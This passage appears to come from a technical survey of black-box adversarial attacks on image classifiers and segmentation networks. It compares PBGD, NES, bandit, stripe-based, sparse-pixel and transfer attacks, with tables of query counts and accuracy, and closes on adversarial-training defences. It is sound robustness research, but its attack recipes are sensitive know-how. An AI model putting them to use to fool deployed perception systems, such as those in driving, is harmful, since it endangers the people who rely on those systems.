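The averages understate the improvement because they cover only successful attacks, and a stronger attack also succeeds on harder images. On the images that NES fooled, the full attack needed 703 queries compared with NES's 1,735 for l-infinity, and 999 compared with 2,938 for l2. But on VGG-16 with an l2 budget and the same settings, the full attack failed on 17.2% of images and NES on 11.6%.

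Most of the l2 improvement came from the tiles. When Cheng and colleagues later reran the l2 attacks on Inception-v3 with other settings, the running guess alone succeeded less often than NES (92.4% against 95.5%), but adding tiles raised its success rate to 97.2% and cut the average number of queries from 1,560 to 874.

The running guess may add little because the perturbation already accumulates earlier estimates. On a linear loss, PBGD's δ is the same sum of two-point estimates as v until the projection changes δ. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, analysed a related method that uses the previous estimate as its guess. They proved that for smooth losses the guess keeps some of its alignment with the gradient when steps are shorter than the best step size. At half the best step size, its squared cosine with the new gradient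 is at least a quarter of its squared cosine with the old gradient. This lower bound falls to zero at the best step size.

In their attacks on 500 images of handwritten digits, reusing the previous estimate lowered the median number of queries from 777 to 484. When the steps were half as long, it lowered the median from 1,596 to 572. Reusing the estimate thus made the attack less sensitive to a badly chosen step size, which is useful because the attacker doesn't know the best one.

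### Two meanings of "bandit"

Qu et al. and Ilyas et al. both describe their attacks as bandit optimisation, but they define the action and feedback differently. In PBGD, the action is a perturbation, and the feedback is the attack loss. In *Prior Convictions*, the action is a guess at the gradient, and the feedback is the slope of the attack loss along that guess.

The second problem fits bandit theory better. The slope along a fixed guess changes as the image moves, but the theory allows rewards to change between rounds. The slope is also linear in the guess, apart from a rescaling to length 1, so the shape assumption that fails for PBGD roughly holds here.

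However, low regret would show only that the guesses did about as well as the best single direction, which may be poor if the gradient changes direction during the attack. It would not limit how far the attack's perturbation is from the best one. Ilyas and colleagues do not prove a regret bound for their attack.

### Guesses from a substitute model

An attacker with a substitute model can compute its gradient exactly and use that as the guess. In the method of Cheng and colleagues, called P-RGF (prior-guided random gradient-free), the attacker draws directions that lean towards the guess:

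u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · ξ

Here v is the substitute's gradient scaled to length 1, ξ is a random unit direction perpendicular to v, and λ sets how much the attacker relies on v.

The best λ depends on c, the cosine between v and the true gradient. The attacker can estimate c with few queries from the slope along v and the length of the gradient. One extra query gives the slope along v. The slopes along ten random directions give an estimate of the length, because the average squared slope is 1/N of the squared length. The attack measures this length only once every ten steps.

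For Inception-v3 and 50 directions per step, the formula for the best λ gives 0 when c is below 0.0019. When c is above 0.019, it gives 1, and the attacker uses the substitute's gradient without drawing any random directions. This upper threshold is low because an estimate from 50 random directions typically has a cosine of only 0.014 with the true gradient. Matching a guess with a cosine of 0.1 would take about 2,700 random directions.

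A wrong guess does limited harm as long as the attacker keeps checking it. If the slope along v is negative, the attacker reverses v. If v is perpendicular to the gradient, λ falls to 0 and the attack becomes an ordinary random search, with a few queries wasted. If λ were fixed at 0.5, a useless guess would halve the squared cosine, as if the attacker had discarded half the directions.

The tests covered 1,000 ImageNet images, l2 budgets and a ResNet-152 substitute. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries per success:

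| Attack | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 97.7%, 1,309 | 99.8%, 749 | 99.6%, 673 |
| Guess, λ = 0.5 | 96.5%, 1,119 | 97.8%, 710 | 98.7%, 635 |
| Guess, best λ | 98.1%, 745 | 99.6%, 331 | 99.6%, 265 |
| Tiles, no guess | 99.1%, 910 | 100%, 372 | 99.7%, 429 |
| Tiles and guess, best λ | 99.1%, 649 | 99.8%, 250 | 99.6%, 232 |

With the best λ and no tiles, the guess cut the average number of queries by 61% on ResNet-50, the target closest in design to the substitute, compared with 56% on VGG-16 and 43% on Inception-v3. The cosine similarity between the guess and the true gradient fell during each attack, and so did the best λ. The tiles and the guess also helped against a defence that randomly transforms each submitted image. The attack succeeded against this defence on 19.5% of images with random directions, 54.9% with tiles, 60.4% with the guess,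 and 82.3% with both.

Cheng, Wu and Zhu use the guess more efficiently. The attacker measures the slope along v and along q random directions perpendicular to it, then adds up the resulting parts of the gradient. The squared cosine averages

c² + (1 − c²) · q/(N − 1)

which is never below the q/N of a search without a guess. They prove that for smooth convex losses the convergence guarantee is at least as good as for random search, whatever the guess, at the price of one extra query per step. They leave losses that aren't convex, such as those of neural networks, to future work.

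These results concern classifiers. For segmentation, the weak transfer that Xie and colleagues found in 2017 doesn't rule out useful guesses of the gradient. A guess whose cosine with the true gradient is far too small for a transfer attack could still replace thousands of random directions.

### Learned spaces

The attacker can also learn the small space from data. In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) computed gradients on a reference model and used them to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. The attacker then draws random vectors in the compressed space and expands them into image directions.

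Adding this to the bandit attack from *Prior Convictions* reduced the median l2 size of the smallest successful perturbation, measured on 100 images per model, from 11.18 to about 2.7 on one ImageNet classifier and from 10.55 to about 4.0 on another.

Their theoretical argument doesn't apply to segmentation. A classifier's loss depends on the image only through one logit per class, so its gradient at any point is a linear combination of at most one vector per class. With 1,000 classes, these vectors span only a tiny part of the image space. A segmentation model has one logit per class for every pixel, or about ten million for a reduced Cityscapes image. That is more than the image's 1.57 million values, so the argument doesn't reduce the number of dimensions to search. The gradients may still lie in a small space in practice, but only measurements on segmentation models can show this.

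Other recent attacks also need preparation. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes CGAttack, which learns a distribution of perturbations on substitute models and then updates part of that distribution through queries. It also describes DifAttack, which trains an autoencoder to separate an image's adversarial features from its visual features and then searches only the adversarial ones.

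Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, take the small search space from an image generator. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion produces an image by removing noise step by step from a compressed version called a latent. The attacker converts the original image into a partly noisy latent, then uses the target model's scores to change the latent during the last five steps. The paper applies existing estimators, including NES, the 2018 bandit attack and four other methods, to latents instead of pixels.

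With 720 queries per image, NES lowered the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet classifiers from 89.4% to 12.6%. The bandit attack lowered it to 16.7%, and the best transfer attack to 17.7%. The running guess may have worked less well because the attack divides its queries into six short searches.

The paper's main addition is steering the generator as well. In one version, the attacker steers it towards the target model's second most likely class. This lowered accuracy further in every test but made the images look less natural. In another, the attacker searches for a slightly altered text prompt, which preserved image quality. For NES, however, using a similar number of extra queries to search the latent worked better than searching for a prompt (12.6% accuracy against 16.3%).

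The attack doesn't limit the final change in pixel values, so its results aren't comparable with PBGD's. Chen, Cheng and colleagues tested only classifiers. Steering towards a single competing class has no obvious equivalent in segmentation, where every pixel has its own label.

### A coarse grid against segmentation models

Hu and colleagues attacked segmentation models by combining a small search space with a two-point estimator. Their targets, which include SegGPT, take an example image and its coloured labelling as a prompt, then colour a new image in the same style. The attacker sees no confidence scores, but can compute a usable loss from the output because its colours can shift gradually.

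The attacker doesn't know which prompt the user will choose, so the perturbation has to work with prompts that weren't used in the attack. Hu and colleagues tested each perturbation with ten such prompts. Their main attack pushes the colours of foreground objects towards the background colour, so that the objects disappear from the labelling. They measure foreground retention, the share of the original foreground still visible. A variant gives separate objects the same colour, so that they merge.

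The attacker searches a 64 by 64 grid with three colour values per cell, 12,288 in total, and enlarges it smoothly to the model's 448 by 448 pixels. The perturbation covers only the foreground and a margin around it. Each step averages Spall's estimator over 32 directions, and the attack keeps the best perturbation found. The queries shift each grid value by 8 steps on the 256-step brightness scale. This prevents rounding to 8 bits from erasing the signal, which could happen in PBGD with a small γ.

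The grid makes each estimate much more accurate. With 32 directions, the typical cosine is about 0.05 on the grid, which has 12,288 dimensions, and would be 0.007 at full resolution, which has 602,112. The whole attack uses 19,200 directions, which is more than the number of dimensions in the grid. On a linear loss, the sum of all the estimates would reach a cosine of 0.78 with the gradient on the grid, compared with 0.18 for a full-resolution search. Restricting the perturbation to the foreground further reduces the number of relevant dimensions.

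The next table shows how the attack on SegGPT progressed on 200 photographs of people, with an l-infinity budget of 16/255. "Instance" means that each object has its own colour, and "semantic" that each class does:

| Queries | Instance, mean | Instance, median | Semantic, mean | Semantic, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,500 | 0.651 | 0.824 | 0.623 | 0.721 |
| 13,000 | 0.508 | 0.591 | 0.497 | 0.554 |
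| 26,000 | 0.265 | 0.226 | 0.368 | 0.414 |
| 39,000 | 0.148 | 0.002 | 0.293 | 0.297 |

By the end, the instance-style foreground was almost entirely gone in half of the images, but mean retention was still 0.148 because the other images kept more of it. Other models held up better in a separate comparison, where mean retention was 0.155 for SegGPT, 0.460 for Painter (another model of this kind), and 0.522 and 0.613 for two models that segment text.

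Hu and colleagues also spent the same budget and number of queries on other objectives. One moved the output as far as possible from the original. Another tried to reproduce, pixel by pixel, the output that the successful attack had achieved:

| Perturbation | Instance retention | Semantic retention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Random noise | 0.987 | 0.988 |
| Move away from the original output | 0.997 | 0.992 |
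| Match the attacked output | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Push towards the background colour | 0.148 | 0.293 |

The estimator and the grid were therefore not enough by themselves, and whether the foreground disappeared depended on the objective. The first control may have failed partly because its loss is a squared distance from the original output. This loss has zero gradient at the unaltered image, so the first pairs of queries provide almost no information.

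The matching result is harder to explain. Where the attack had erased the foreground, the output to be matched should have been close to plain background, so the two objectives should have been nearly the same. Hu and colleagues report the controls only under the unseen prompts, so it is unclear whether the search failed to match the output or matched it but the effect did not carry over to those prompts.

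The attack also depended on the attacker's prompt, which paired the image under attack with the model's first output for it. When Hu and colleagues replaced this prompt with a random example, SegGPT's instance retention rose from 0.155 to 0.918. They didn't compare the grid with a full-resolution search, so the experiment can't show how much the grid contributed.

They also tested what happens when SegGPT labels training data for another model. When 30% of the 120 training images contained the perturbation, the second model's object detection score on clean images fell from 0.761 to 0.281.

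### What a small space leaves out

An attacker who searches only a small space can't find perturbations outside it. A fine checkerboard pattern, for example, averages to zero over every tile with an even number of pixels per side. If the gradient were such a pattern, an attacker searching over those tiles would learn nothing about it, however many queries they made. Cheng, Wu and Zhu note that restricting a search to a subspace rules out convergence to the true optimum.

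The loss matters only if the attacker can afford enough queries to notice it. Suppose a grid of 12,288 values holds half the length of the gradient for a reduced Cityscapes image, so A = 0.5. On a linear loss, the typical cosines are:

| Pairs of queries | All 1.57 million values | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| 15,000 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 500,000 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

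The grid is better up to about a million queries, and the full search is better beyond that. At PBGD's default of 15,000 rounds, the grid would be better for any A above about 0.13. None of these papers measures A for a segmentation network, whose gradient may contain more fine detail than a classifier's.

*Powering Up Zeroth-Order Training via Subspace Gradient Orthogonalization* (2026) gives a convergence rate for a similar method of training models. For smooth losses, the average gradient length over T steps is at most proportional to √(r/T) divided by the share of the gradient that the subspace captures, where r is the dimension of the projection. If the subspace captures half as much of the gradient, the same guarantee takes four times as many steps. The theorem assumes that this share never falls below a fixed level. A fixed grid violates this assumption if the search reaches a point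 where no change on the grid raises the loss but a finer change would.

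## What the experiments on segmentation models found

Qu and colleagues tested their black-box attacks mainly on PSPNet with Pascal VOC, HRNet with Cityscapes and PSANet with ADE20K. Without an attack, these networks have mIoU scores of 77.3%, 74.3% and 39.5%, respectively. The attacks ran for 15,000 rounds by default and lowered pixel accuracy on all three. The paper reports most results only as graphs, but it gives exact figures for PSPNet on Pascal VOC, where the network labels 94.4% of pixels correctly without an attack.

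### How far accuracy fell

The next table gives the pixel accuracy left by CR-PBGD and by CR-PGD, its white-box counterpart:

| l2 budget | CR-PBGD | CR-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.7% | 17.9% |
| 10 | 52.9% | 13.7% |
| 15 | 45.5% | 10.4% |

At the default budget of 10, the black-box attack CR-PBGD makes PSPNet mislabel 47% of the pixels. This is a large effect for an attacker who sees only scores, but an attacker who knows the gradient can do far more damage with a smaller budget. In the white-box tests described earlier, CR-PGD caused errors in 69.1% of pixels with a budget of only 1.5.

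Noisy gradient estimates explain only part of this gap. On a linear loss with 1.57 million values, 15,000 two-point estimates add up to a direction whose cosine with the gradient is about 0.1, and Pascal VOC images have fewer values, which would make the cosine higher. A black-box budget of 15 should therefore reduce accuracy at least as much as a white-box budget of 1.5, yet it left 45.5% of pixels correct instead of 30.9%. The curvature of the loss or a poorly matched step size could explain the rest.

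With the same number of queries, CR-PBGD lowered pixel accuracy more than PBGD did on all three networks, and accuracy kept falling as the number of rounds grew. Qu and colleagues show this comparison only in graphs, without error bars. Both attacks draw random directions, so without repeated runs a reader can't tell how much of a small difference is due to chance.

### The comparison of estimators

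With the same network and a budget of 10, the one-point estimator left 76.9% of pixels correct and NES left 77.4%, compared with 52.9% for CR-PBGD. The attack loss rose steadily with two-point estimates but was unstable and sometimes fell with one-point estimates.

The published step size may explain why the one-point attack did so badly. Images in Pascal VOC are commonly 500 by 375 pixels. For an image of that size with an average cross-entropy of 0.2, a one-point estimate with γ = 1 has a length of 37,500, even if the code averages the loss over pixels instead of summing it. Multiplying that by the step size of 0.0005 gives a step of nearly 19, almost twice the whole budget, and a smaller γ makes the step even longer. With such long steps, the final perturbation consists mostly of the last few random directions. The 76.9% figure may therefore be close to what random noise of length 10 would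 give, but Qu and colleagues don't report a test with plain noise.

The NES result is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't report how many queries NES used in total. It had a population of 100, so it made about 100 queries per round. If NES had the same 30,000 queries as PBGD, it ran for only 300 rounds and, with an unchanged step size, would have moved about one fiftieth as far uphill. If it ran for 15,000 rounds, it made 1.5 million queries, and its more accurate estimates should have produced a stronger attack than PBGD, but its attack was weaker. The result is therefore poor evidence that two-point estimates beat NES when both use the same number of queries.

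The comparison also changes two things at once, because the 52.9% figure includes the effect of the pixel weights. Qu and colleagues give no exact figure for plain PBGD. They left out ZOO because of the number of queries it needs, and they cite the bandit attack from *Prior Convictions* but didn't test it. That attack would have been the most informative comparison, since it adds tiles and a running guess to the same kind of estimate.

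None of the later attack studies discussed below tests PBGD. All the measurements of it given here therefore come from its inventors.

### Stripes and 200 queries

Chen and colleagues used far fewer queries to compare eight attacks on five networks. They tested 150 images from Cityscapes and 250 from ADE20K, and averaged the results of three runs of each attack. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 steps on the 256-step brightness scale.

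The attacker sees only the labels the network predicts and uses the image's mIoU to guide the attack. Computing mIoU requires the true labels or a stand-in, such as the network's first prediction. Chen and colleagues found that random search works better when guided by mIoU than by pixel accuracy.

The table gives the mIoU left by each attack, in percent:

| Attack | PSPNet, Cityscapes, 50 queries | PSPNet, Cityscapes, 200 queries | SegFormer, Cityscapes, 200 queries | PSPNet, ADE20K, 200 queries |
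|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.83 | 77.83 | 80.43 | 37.68 |
| Random noise | 48.81 | 47.18 | 56.07 | 27.36 |
| NES | 48.34 | 47.40 | 55.34 | 26.26 |
| ZO-SignSGD | 46.69 | 45.80 | 54.81 | 26.47 |
| Square | 48.47 | 49.18 | 52.18 | 25.89 |
| SimBA | 46.27 | 40.22 | 52.67 | 22.92 |
| SignHunter | 33.52 | 26.04 | 34.18 | 20.16 |
| Bandit attack (*Prior Convictions*) | 20.81 | 17.55 | 36.14 | 23.93 |
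| Discrete Linear Attack | 2.14 | 2.06 | 17.78 | 9.85 |

The random-noise attack adds a little noise to every value and keeps the result if mIoU falls. NES does no better than this attack on PSPNet, because 200 queries in so many dimensions give a gradient estimate almost perpendicular to the true gradient. PBGD would complete only 100 rounds in this test, so it would probably do about as well as NES.

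The strongest method, the Discrete Linear Attack, doesn't estimate a gradient. It searches over patterns of stripes in two stages:

1. For the first fifth of the queries, the attacker tries random patterns, alternating between horizontal and vertical stripes. Each row or column becomes brighter or darker by the full 8 steps. The attacker keeps the pattern with the lowest mIoU.
2. For the remaining queries, the attacker swaps brighter and darker in the whole pattern, then in each half, each quarter and so on down to single rows or columns. The attacker keeps every swap that lowers mIoU.

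Using stripes reduces the search on a 1024 by 512 pixel image from 1.57 million continuous values to 512 signs for horizontal stripes or 1,024 for vertical ones. On SegFormer, the attack left an mIoU of 18.89% after 10 queries, 18.12% after 50 and 17.78% after 200. With 10 queries, the first stage tries only two patterns, so almost all of the damage comes from the stripes themselves. The search adds about one percentage point, which means the smaller search space explains little of the attack's success.

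A separate test by Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Restricting random noise to changes of exactly 8 steps up or down lowered PSPNet's mIoU after 50 queries from 48.81% to 33.57%. The next 150 queries lowered it by only 0.03 points more. These experiments thus measure how sensitive the networks are to certain patterns more than how well an attacker can learn from feedback.

Chen and colleagues suggest that stripes work because a segmentation network uses context from a wide area, so a local change can affect labels elsewhere. They also found that updates to overlapping patches interfere with one another, while patches that don't overlap destroy the outlines of objects. This may be why the bandit attack, which uses tiles, did much better than NES on PSPNet.

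### A few pixels changed a lot

*SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) also lets the attacker see only labels, but limits how many pixels can change instead of how much each one changes. The attacker can set each colour value of a chosen pixel to either 0 or 255. The goal is to change about 5% of the pixels using at most 1,000 queries.

SegPAR first queries the model with the original image and divides the image into regions according to the predicted labels. In each region, a reinforcement-learning agent picks which pixels to change and their new colours, adjusting its choices according to a reward. The attacker keeps the best changes and adds more in the next step. Working by region stops the search from using all its queries on one part of the image that is large or easy to attack.

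SegPAR's reward penalizes pixels that return to their original labels. An earlier version of the reward counted every label that changed since the previous step. If two pixels leave their original labels while five others return to theirs, the earlier version counts seven successes, although fewer pixels now differ from the original prediction. SegPAR compares each label with the original prediction, so the same step scores −3. This feedback doesn't require the true labels, which Song and colleagues use only to measure the final result.

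They tested the attack on 100 images from each dataset. The table gives mIoU before and after it:

| Network | Cityscapes | ADE20K | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | 79.3% → 5.7% | 38.0% → 8.7% | 86.0% → 24.0% |
| DeepLabV3 | 79.8% → 10.1% | 37.7% → 8.0% | 86.1% → 23.8% |
| SegFormer | 80.2% → 34.1% | 41.2% → 20.9% | – |
| SETR | 78.0% → 48.1% | 39.7% → 24.9% | – |

The attack changed between 2.2% and 4.0% of the pixels. It used an average of 919 queries against PSPNet on Cityscapes. In the same setting, RFPAR, the earlier method that SegPAR builds on, reduced the mIoU to 15.3% and changed 4.6% of the pixels.

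SegFormer and SETR are transformers, which use attention to relate distant parts of an image. Both were more robust than the two convolutional networks, and SegFormer was also the most robust network in Chen and colleagues' tests. MaskFormer also uses a transformer, but the stripe attack lowered its mIoU on Cityscapes from 73.9% to 2.8%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the convolutional structure of its backbone, the part that extracts features from the image.

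The new reward doesn't help every attack. When Song and colleagues added it to Sparse-RS, a random search over pixels, the mIoU left on Pascal VOC with PSPNet fell from 53.6% to 30.4%. But on Cityscapes it made RFPAR weaker, raising the remaining mIoU from 15.3% to 17.1%. Song and colleagues think larger images make useful changes too rare for the agent to learn from, a problem that searching by region reduces.

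Working region by region also made the attack more effective on small objects. On DeepLabV3, the scores for traffic signs, traffic lights, pedestrians and riders fell sharply within about 200 queries.

### Why the attacks can't be ranked

A score of 5.7% looks much worse for the network than one of 52.9%, but the experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | CR-PBGD | Discrete Linear Attack | SegPAR |
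|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | scores for every label | labels | labels |
| Reference | true labels | true labels | first prediction |
| Queries | 37,500 | 10 to 200 | up to 1,000 |
| Limit on the change | l2 norm of 10 | 8 brightness steps per value | about 5% of pixels |
| Reported measure | mainly pixel accuracy | mIoU | mIoU |

The attacks' limits allow very different amounts of change. On a 1024 by 512 image, stripes that alter every value by 8 steps have an l2 norm of about 39, nearly four times the budget of CR-PBGD. SegPAR's changes have an l2 norm of about 118 if it alters 3.5% of the pixels by half the brightness range. The order is different in the l-infinity norm. Qu and colleagues allow nearly 13 steps per value in their l-infinity tests, more than the stripes use, while SegPAR can change a value by the full 255 steps.

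Pixel accuracy can't be converted into mIoU either. Qu and colleagues do plot mIoU, but they don't give exact values. Several of these studies use PSPNet on Cityscapes, but even its clean mIoU differs between them. It is 72.7% in Qu and colleagues' tests, 77.83% in those of Chen and colleagues and 79.3% in those of Song and colleagues.

The results show that an attacker can cause severe errors without PBGD's scores or its tens of thousands of queries, as long as the perturbation limit allows strong patterns or large changes to a few pixels. They don't show which attack would do best within an l2 budget of 10. That would require running the attacks on the same network and images, with the same feedback and number of queries.

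### Transfer from substitute models

Qu and colleagues dismiss transfer attacks in a footnote, citing the 2017 result in which pixel accuracy dropped by only 3 to 5%. Later tests give a very different picture. Cai and colleagues attacked networks trained on Cityscapes with an l-infinity budget of 8 steps. Their results for PSPNet, given as mIoU, depend on its backbone, which has either 50 or 101 layers:

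| Attack | PSPNet, 50 layers | PSPNet, 101 layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.92% | 78.28% |
| PGD on one substitute | 4.76% | 21.72% |
| Six substitutes, no queries | 3.62% | 4.91% |
| Six substitutes, 20 queries | 0.90% | 1.55% |

The only substitute model was DeepLabV3 with a 50-layer backbone. Ordinary PGD on this network lowered the mIoU of the 101-layer PSPNet by 56 points without any queries. Against the 50-layer PSPNet, the same attack did nearly as well as white-box PGD, which reduced the mIoU to 3.43%.

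For each of the 20 queries, the attacker raises or lowers the weight of one substitute's loss, crafts a new image and sends it to the target. The attacker keeps the weight that works best and moves on to the next substitute. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four steps. The feedback matters more when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Cai and colleagues tried to relabel the region of each image's largest class, often road or buildings, as an unlikely class. With five substitutes, they got the 101-layer PSPNet to give the chosen label to 24% of the region's pixels without queries and 69% with 20 queries.

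All the substitutes had 50-layer backbones of the same family as the targets, which probably helped. Park, Park and Shin (2025), in *FSPGD*, tested transfer between less similar designs. Their attack changes the features in the middle of the substitute network instead of maximising the loss on the final labels. It first makes the features of separate objects of the same class less alike, then pushes all the features away from those of the original image. They argue that these features are more similar across networks than the final outputs.

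The next table gives mIoU on Cityscapes when the substitute is a 50-layer PSPNet and the budget is again 8 steps. DAG is the attack that Xie and colleagues introduced in 2017:

| Target | No attack | DAG | PGD | FSPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, 101 layers | 65.65% | 36.76% | 18.80% | 5.12% |
| DeepLabV3, 101 layers | 67.16% | 33.47% | 19.35% | 3.29% |
| SegFormer | 60.58% | 50.24% | 48.92% | 41.30% |
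| Mask2Former | 68.24% | 60.64% | 59.66% | 47.30% |

Even the 2017 attack lowers the mIoU of the larger PSPNet by 29 points here. The old figure of 3 to 5% is therefore a poor guide to transfer in general, since the result depends on the networks, the budget and the measure. Transfer to transformers is much weaker, but a difference in design doesn't always protect the target. With the transformer SegFormer as the substitute, Park and colleagues lowered the mIoU of the 50-layer PSPNet from 64.62% to 10.09%.

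A transfer attack can also be very fast once prepared. In *GenSeg*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues train a network that produces a perturbation for any new image in one pass. They test it on semantic segmentation and two related tasks that separate individual objects, and report that the perturbations transfer between models better than those from earlier attacks.

Transfer is thus a serious alternative to PBGD when the attacker can obtain substitutes, which are similar networks trained on similar data. Hu and colleagues note that black-box attacks on ordinary segmentation models generally rely on them. PBGD needs neither a substitute nor training data. This advantage matters most when the target has an unusual set of labels, or when its design differs from that of every available substitute.

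### Adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a network on attacked images so that it learns to label them correctly. Qu and colleagues tested a fast version, FastADT, which creates each attacked image with a single gradient step from a random starting point. On Pascal VOC, FastADT raised PSPNet's pixel accuracy under the CR-PBGD attack from 52.9% to 71.5% with an l2 budget of 10.

This is a clear improvement, but Qu and colleagues don't give the exact accuracy of the defended network without an attack. Adversarial training usually lowers that accuracy, and their graphs show that it did here. The difference between 94.4% and 71.5% is therefore due to both the adversarial training and the attack.

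The white-box attack CR-PGD still did much more damage than the black-box CR-PBGD. The paper gives two figures for FastADT against CR-PGD on Pascal VOC with the same budget, 41.4% and 45.6%. The second is also its figure for Cityscapes, so one of them may be a copying error. Both are far above the 13.7% without a defence and far below the 71.5% under CR-PBGD. Qu and colleagues warn against judging a defence by its performance against a weak black-box attack, because the attacker can switch to a better one.

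Song and colleagues provide a broader test with a query attack. They ran SegPAR against networks trained with standard adversarial training (SAT) and with a later method called DDC-AT. The table gives mIoU before and after the attack:

| Network | Cityscapes | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, undefended | 79.3% → 5.7% | 86.0% → 24.0% |
| PSPNet, SAT | 67.7% → 38.4% | 89.1% → 33.2% |
| PSPNet, DDC-AT | 71.4% → 40.5% | 83.5% → 38.2% |
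| DeepLabV3, undefended | 79.8% → 10.1% | 86.1% → 23.8% |
| DeepLabV3, SAT | 69.3% → 39.4% | 77.5% → 32.6% |
| DeepLabV3, DDC-AT | 71.0% → 42.8% | 82.8% → 29.7% |

On Cityscapes, the defences lowered mIoU by 8 to 12 points on unaltered images and saved 29 to 35 points under attack. On Pascal VOC, they saved only 6 to 14 points under attack. Song and colleagues suggest that the larger Cityscapes images make it harder to find the right pixels. The SAT version of PSPNet scores higher on unaltered Pascal VOC images than the undefended version, which is unusual and may mean the two networks differ in more than the defence.

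Adversarial training normally uses small changes spread over the whole image, so these networks were not trained against SegPAR's few large changes. Transfer attacks with a small l-infinity budget are closer to that training, and the defences blocked most of their effect. FSPGD with convolutional substitutes reduced the mIoU of every undefended convolutional network tested to 22.3% or less. Park and colleagues report that networks trained with SAT or DDC-AT kept an mIoU of 51.9% to 70.3% under FSPGD, compared with 69.7% to 76.8% without an attack.

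SAT dates from 2017 and DDC-AT from 2021, so these tests don't show how newer robust segmentation models respond to query attacks. The only exact figure for CR-PBGD against any defence is 71.5%, for one network on one dataset.
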